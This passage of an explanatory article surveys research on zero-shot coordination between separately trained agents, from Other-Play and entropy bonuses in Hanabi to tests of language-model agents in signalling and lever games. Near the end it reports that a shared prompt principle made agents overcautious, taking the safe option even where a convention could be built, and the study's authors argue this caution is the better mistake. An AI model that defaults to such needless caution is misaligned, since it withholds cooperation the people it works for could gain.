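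### A road where nothing distinguishes left from right

In the two-driver game, both sides of the road are equally good, and there is no distinct third option like the tenth lever. Other-Play would swap left and right for one of the drivers in half of the training episodes. A driver that always keeps right would then match its partner half the time and average −2. Always keeping left, tossing a coin, or following any other policy would give the same average, so the method gives the drivers no reason to prefer one policy over another.

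If drivers could also pull over for a guaranteed payoff of 0, Other-Play would train them to do that, because 0 is better than −2. Two drivers trained this way would avoid crashing but make no progress.

A small difference between the sides could be enough to make agents choose the same one. Suppose that a safe pass is worth 1 on the right and 0.7 on the left, as in the example based on Sweden before 1967. Swapping the sides now changes the game, so Other-Play no longer swaps them during training, and the best policy is to keep right. Separately trained agents would then all keep right, as long as none got stuck on the left early in training.

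Without such a difference, the drivers can use a rule from outside the game. Other-Play does not use names, because two designers may have labelled things differently. But engineers at every car company know what "right" means, so a law can use the word. Drivers then need no time to settle on a rule when they meet, and the law works even for drivers who cannot see each other yet.

The remaining possibility is that agents coordinate through a signal. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested this with five equivalent cards. Two agents have seven steps to point at cards, then each privately picks one, and they earn 1 if they pick the same card. Random picks earn 0.2 on average. Agents trained by self-play matched perfectly with their own partners but only at chance level with agents from other training runs. Agents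 trained with Other-Play matched at chance level with both.

Benintendi and colleagues then let each agent see which cards its partner's network was giving most weight to, a rough equivalent of following someone's gaze. An extra training term rewarded agents for attending to the card their partner would attend to next. These agents scored 0.87 with the partners they had trained with and 0.82 with new ones. All three parts of the method were necessary. Agents that could not see their partner's attention did no better than agents trained with plain Other-Play, those without the extra term stayed at chance, and those without shuffling went back to private codes.

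A very simple rule would score about as well. If both agents point at random until they point at the same card, and then stick to it, they match within eight attempts 83% of the time. With two sides of a road instead of five cards, they would match 99.6% of the time. But if each attempt took half a second, about as long as Siebinga's walkers need to notice a change, eight attempts would take four seconds, during which two cars approaching each other at 50 km/h each would close a gap of 110 metres. The rule also assumes that both agents stick to a successful choice, but Treutlein and colleagues' agents disagreed about whether to do so.

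The method gives agents direct access to part of their partner's network. Cars don't have this access, so they would need a visible substitute, such as moving to one side early, which helped people pass a robot in Goyal and colleagues' hallway experiment.

### Keeping choices random for longer

The best recent Hanabi results come from a much simpler change. Many training methods include a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how random an agent's choices are, to stop the agent from settling on a habit too early. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, 2025) raised this bonus to about five times their comparison weight, or eight times in five-player games. After training, they removed the randomness by having each agent always take its most probable action.

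| Players | Small bonus: with itself | Small bonus: with other runs | Large bonus: with itself | Large bonus: with other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A second network design scored 24.46 with two players and 23.59 with five. The previous best cross-play score for two players was 24.30. In 2020, Other-Play had scored 22.07, though its agents' networks differed more from each other.

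Forkel and colleagues also proved that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which treats equivalent options alike. A possible explanation is that an elaborate code helps little when the partner often acts at random. On the symmetric road, however, a policy that treats left and right alike picks each side with equal probability. Benintendi and colleagues also tried large bonuses in their card game, and strangers still matched only at chance level.

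The bonus can also prevent useful cooperation. Forkel and colleagues used a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob guesses which, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, but the two have never agreed on what the light means. She can also lose points to show Bob the animal, or quit for 1 point. When showing the animal took away 3 points, agents with a large bonus learned to do it and earned 7. When it took away 8, showing the animal would still have earned 2, but they quit because Bob acted too randomly during training for the clue to be worth 8 points.

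Agents from separate training runs differ less than agents from separate companies would. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, addressed part of this gap by writing 22 variants of Other-Play for Yokai, another cooperative card game, and keeping the 11 that played well enough with themselves. Agents from different variants averaged 4.85 when paired, compared with 4.89 for agents from the same variant, a difference well within the margin of error. The result is encouraging, but one team chose all the variants, and independent companies might interpret the method in ways it did not consider.

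### Training with a wider range of partners

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) distinguishes methods like these, which avoid conventions, from methods that train agents with many different partners, as Gigaflow did. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*. They block some of the game's states during training, so that agents meet partners who play imperfectly in many different ways. They report better coordination with unfamiliar partners, including people.

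Training with varied partners does not settle an arbitrary choice that both sides have to make at once. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained to do well with many self-play partners in the lever game would pick one of the nine equal levers at random, because that is what those partners do. It would earn 0.11 with them, and a driver trained among partners who keep left half the time would have the same problem. Varied training helps more when a partner reveals its habits early enough for the agent to adapt.

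### Language models that find their own choice natural

Language models could in principle do better than agents without labels, because they have all learned from similar text. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine small games. In its version of the cat-and-dog game, Alice can show Bob the animal for a guaranteed 5 points or rely on the light, which earns 10 if they interpret it alike and −10 if they don't. Partners with no shared code average 0 when they rely on the light.

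Many of the models relied on the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then switched the light on for a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, wrote that it was natural for the light to mean a dog. When Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical copy, the share of games in which GPT-5.2 showed the animal fell from about 75% to 5%. Instead, it always switched the light on, for cats and dogs alike, so its partner could not use the light to tell which animal it had seen.

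Most of these tests used models from late 2025, but newer models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 showed it more often when they reasoned for longer. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose the safe option more reliably than several much larger ones.

Shared text did help in some games. When models wrote a complete strategy as a program, nearly all of them matched A with 1 and C with 2 in a game where methods that ignore names would have earned a smaller, safe reward. But labels can also conflict with payoffs. In a variant of the lever game, one lever paid slightly more and another carried a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the better-paid lever and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow. Both rules were sensible, but the two models would have failed to coordinate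 if paired. Alphabetical order is not a safe rule either, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short written principle and include it in every agent's prompt. Their principle is to avoid any choice that depends on an arbitrary convention or on roles that the players could swap. With this principle, models that chose their actions one at a time consistently took the safe 5 points. The principle lowered the failure rate in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Models that wrote programs benefited less, because their programs often failed to handle unusual cases.

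The principle also made agents too cautious. They kept taking the safe option even in games that gave them time to build a convention together. Hayler and colleagues prefer this mistake to wrongly guessing a stranger's convention, which can do far more harm than a missed opportunity. On a road, though, the safe option is often to stop, and a car that stops for every stranger will eventually meet another that does the same, leaving both waiting.
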